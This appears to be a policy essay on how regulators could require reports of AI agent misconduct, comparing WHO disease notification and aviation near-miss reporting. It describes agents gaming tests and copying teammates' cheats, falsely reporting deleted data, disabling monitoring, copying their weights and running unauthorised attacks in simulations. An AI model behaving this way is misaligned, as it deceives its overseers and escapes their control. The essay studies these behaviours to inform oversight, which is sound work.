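Most of the reports would also concern trivial events. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents 3,607 complaints about AI agents, mostly from users' public posts. A language model rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% (121) severe. A regulator could investigate 121 allegations, but if it read only those, it would again be waiting for serious damage.

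Harmless cheating still matters because it can spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When the shared record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating rate could therefore rise even if a developer stopped each cheat it found.

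Cheating may also lead to worse behaviour. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment.

### Why a change in the rate needs a common test

A developer could instead report when the rate of cheating rose or crossed a limit, like the tolerance limits banks set for fraud. It would then send a few reports a year rather than thousands a day. But the rate depends on the test, so a developer that designed its own test could keep the rate low by using easy scenarios or a narrow definition of cheating.

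The amount of cheating found also depends on who or what looks for it. AISI calls its figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some attempts. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise describes its results as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in a widely used set of coding tasks, so that software can detect whether an agent takes one without a human or AI judge. This method measures only the kinds of cheating for which someone thought to plant an opportunity.

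A common test also has to be large. Gray Swan's estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a new version that scored 6% might be no worse. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly this many runs of each version:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 4% to 6%, n is about 1,860. The formula assumes independent runs, so repeating the same 25 scenarios would be less informative than using new ones.

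The approach has already given an early warning. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it and two earlier OpenAI models in simulated hacking tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the new model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than its predecessors, though nobody was harmed. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. These results measure different behaviour in different versions, which is why a regulator shouldn't rely on a single rate.

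Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. It funds its public tests itself under a conflict-of-interest policy, but Faisal notes that it also sells private tests to AI developers. If a legal duty depended on such scores, a public body would need to choose or at least check the test.

### Diseases that countries must always report

Some events are so dangerous that a single case is enough to require a report. Under the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on outbreaks that may spread between countries, governments must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, however mild, within 24 hours of assessing it. For other events, governments consider whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread internationally, and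 whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. They must notify the WHO if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes.

The list worked well in April 2009, when the United States told the WHO about two children in California who had recovered from a new strain of swine flu. The WHO declared an international emergency a week later. The list worked less well in December 2019. The pneumonia cases in Wuhan had no known cause, so they didn't match anything on the list, and officials would have had to rely on the four questions. The WHO first learned of the outbreak from a statement on the website of the city's health commission. Two outbreaks can't show how reliable the rule is in general, but they illustrate its main weakness, that nobody can list a disease before discovering it.

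Gomez and colleagues modelled their immediate escalation criterion on this list. They would accept a trigger that applies before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Stolen model weights meet these conditions, but the visa applications don't. A false denial might, if it concealed something on the list.

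A list of triggers for AI agents could include entering another organisation's computers, disabling monitoring and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. The list would have to stay short, because including cheating would produce too many reports. It would also need a general clause like the four questions, since the next dangerous behaviour may be one nobody has seen.

### Confidential reports in aviation

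In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The accident helped persuade the US government to set up the confidential reporting system that NASA runs.

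Pilots have a strong reason to use it, because those who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not for an accident or a crime. Wei and Heim count at least eight other voluntary programmes that the aviation regulator runs itself, for groups such as air traffic controllers, flight attendants and technicians. Several channels are useful because different people see different things. In the study of wildlife collisions that put coverage at 91%, controllers and their colleagues supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

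That study is only indirect evidence for near-miss reporting, because a bird strike is an actual collision. Reports to NASA's system are voluntary, so nobody can use them to calculate how often near misses happen. The system's effect on accidents is also hard to separate from that of better aircraft and training. The best evidence for the system is that pilots keep using it, and that some reports describe a danger other crews would otherwise have met unprepared.

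Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted AI equivalent of aviation's confidential reporting system. Copying that system would be hard because only a few companies build the most capable models. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides the pilot among many thousands, but an account of a thousand agents escaping a test would identify the developer. Confidentiality would protect individual engineers better than companies. An engineer who saw an agent lie could report it to an outside body, as pilots report to NASA, without first persuading the company's lawyers that the lie met a legal definition of an incident.

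### Proposals for reporting precursors

Two proposals from 2025 would have left important gaps. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) called for a legal duty to report AI threats to national security, but only after deployment, so it would have missed agents that escaped during tests. A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, published that December, would make companies report deaths, infrastructure failures and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but reporting near misses could stay voluntary.

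In June 2026 members of the US House introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which has a broader trigger based on conduct. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). They would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026). Reportable conduct could include attempts to evade control, gain unauthorised access or resist being shut down, and fines could reach $2 million. An agent that entered a system without permission would be covered even if it did no damage. An earlier draft law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also had a reporting duty, but a separate bill might win support from both parties more quickly, according to PYMNTS.

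GovAI recommended in September that governments make near misses reportable, include events during training, evaluation and internal use, and have serious cases independently investigated. That month Australia consulted on national standards that could require reports of "rogue AI" incidents, according to *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026).

The most precise definition so far appeared in October, in voluntary guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without being instructed to, and that compromises the limits or oversight its operator had set. Such an action counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. A control near miss is an event that made such an incident imminent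 or reasonably foreseeable. The visa applications look like a control incident, but unequal treatment would not be one because the assistant stays within its permissions.

The White House's AI task force has gone further and said developers must disclose incidents immediately. But Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when agents break out. Companies therefore have a good definition that they aren't required to use, and almost nothing meets the definition that triggers California's reporting duty.

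### Whether developers would stop looking

A developer that must report what it finds has a reason to look less carefully. Suppose agents cheat in 1% of a million tasks and reviewers spot every case they read. They find 1,000 cases if they read a tenth of the logs, but only 100 if they read a hundredth. Reading fewer logs cuts the company's reports by 90% without changing the model, and a regulator that counted reports would think the model had improved.

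There is some evidence that companies don't look hard enough for incidents even when they have no duty to report them. Matias and Zhang write that after the break-in at Hugging Face became public, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had previously missed or kept to themselves. They could evidently have found them earlier. *Deviant Machines* describes how the research organisation Transluce built a record from traces on the public internet, outside developers' control. This record moved the earliest known activity by such agents from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025.

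Developers have their own reasons to look for misaligned behaviour, since a model that cheats does worse work for customers and its test scores overstate its abilities. But those reasons weaken when a finding might lead to a lawsuit, so legislators should require developers to search as well as report. They could set a minimum number of randomly chosen logs for developers to review and require each report to state how many the developer read. GovAI also recommends specifying which data developers must keep, which would let an outside investigator repeat the search. It proposes trying out a safe harbour, a promise of lighter treatment for companies that report early and candidly. The promise should depend on whether the company had been looking, because otherwise it would reward companies that waited for an outsider to find the problem.

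### Intent, loopholes and secrecy

It is hard to establish whether an agent meant to deceive. It may have lost track of what it did, or believed that the rules allowed it. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying deceptive intent, and suggests that some models may misunderstand the rules. Gomez and colleagues considered intent as a criterion but rejected it because assessors can rarely determine it when they first see an incident. Similarly, the health regulations require a country to report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

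A reporting rule can rely on facts rather than intent. For example, it could apply when the log shows that an agent deleted a test result and the agent told the engineer that it hadn't. A rule covering every false statement would also include honest mistakes, which language models often make, so it should be limited to false statements about the agent's own actions that affect monitoring or permissions. Investigators could consider intent after the report is filed, just as drug safety assessors consider whether a drug caused a reaction after the reaction is reported.

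Companies could exploit a conduct definition in other ways. The federal guidance depends on limits the operator sets, so an operator that let its agents do almost anything would have few control incidents. A short list of acts that must be reported regardless of permissions would prevent this. The guidance also excludes actions caused mainly by an attacker, for example through hidden instructions on a web page. That makes sense, because someone else is making the agent misbehave, but a developer might blame an attacker too readily, so it should have to keep the evidence.

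Early disclosure carries risks. A detailed account of how an agent got round a control could help a criminal, or another agent, do the same. Hoefer adds that a candid report records what engineers knew and when, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. These are reasons to control who reads a report, but not good reasons to avoid filing one. The regulator could receive the details immediately, warn other developers about the type of failure, and publish a fuller account once they had fixed it. If everything stayed secret, other developers would get no warning, as happened to TWA.

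### Where the rights clause helps by accident

The AI Act's rights clause would cover some misaligned behaviour, although it wasn't written for that purpose. EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in access to services, so the assistant's unequal treatment might infringe an obligation that protects fundamental rights. If the assistant ran on one of the most capable general-purpose models, the provider might have to report the unequal treatment under Article 55, whereas none of the conduct rules would require a report. The provider would still have to measure the gap and decide whether a difference of 0.3 percentage points was unlawful.

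For other behaviour, whether the clause applies depends on what the agent was working on. Suppose a company uses an agent to handle customers' requests to delete their personal data, and rates it by how many requests it closes. The agent marks some as complete without deleting anything, then tells an employee that the data are gone. It has gamed its rating and lied about it. Because the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, the company has probably infringed that right, and the clause could apply.

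If the agent had told the same lie about old software files, the clause wouldn't apply because nobody's rights would be affected, although the lie would reveal just as much about the model. The clause would also exclude most misconduct in a developer's own tests, which seldom involve customers or their data. Those tests are developers' best chance to catch an agent that lies or exceeds its permissions before it reaches the public.
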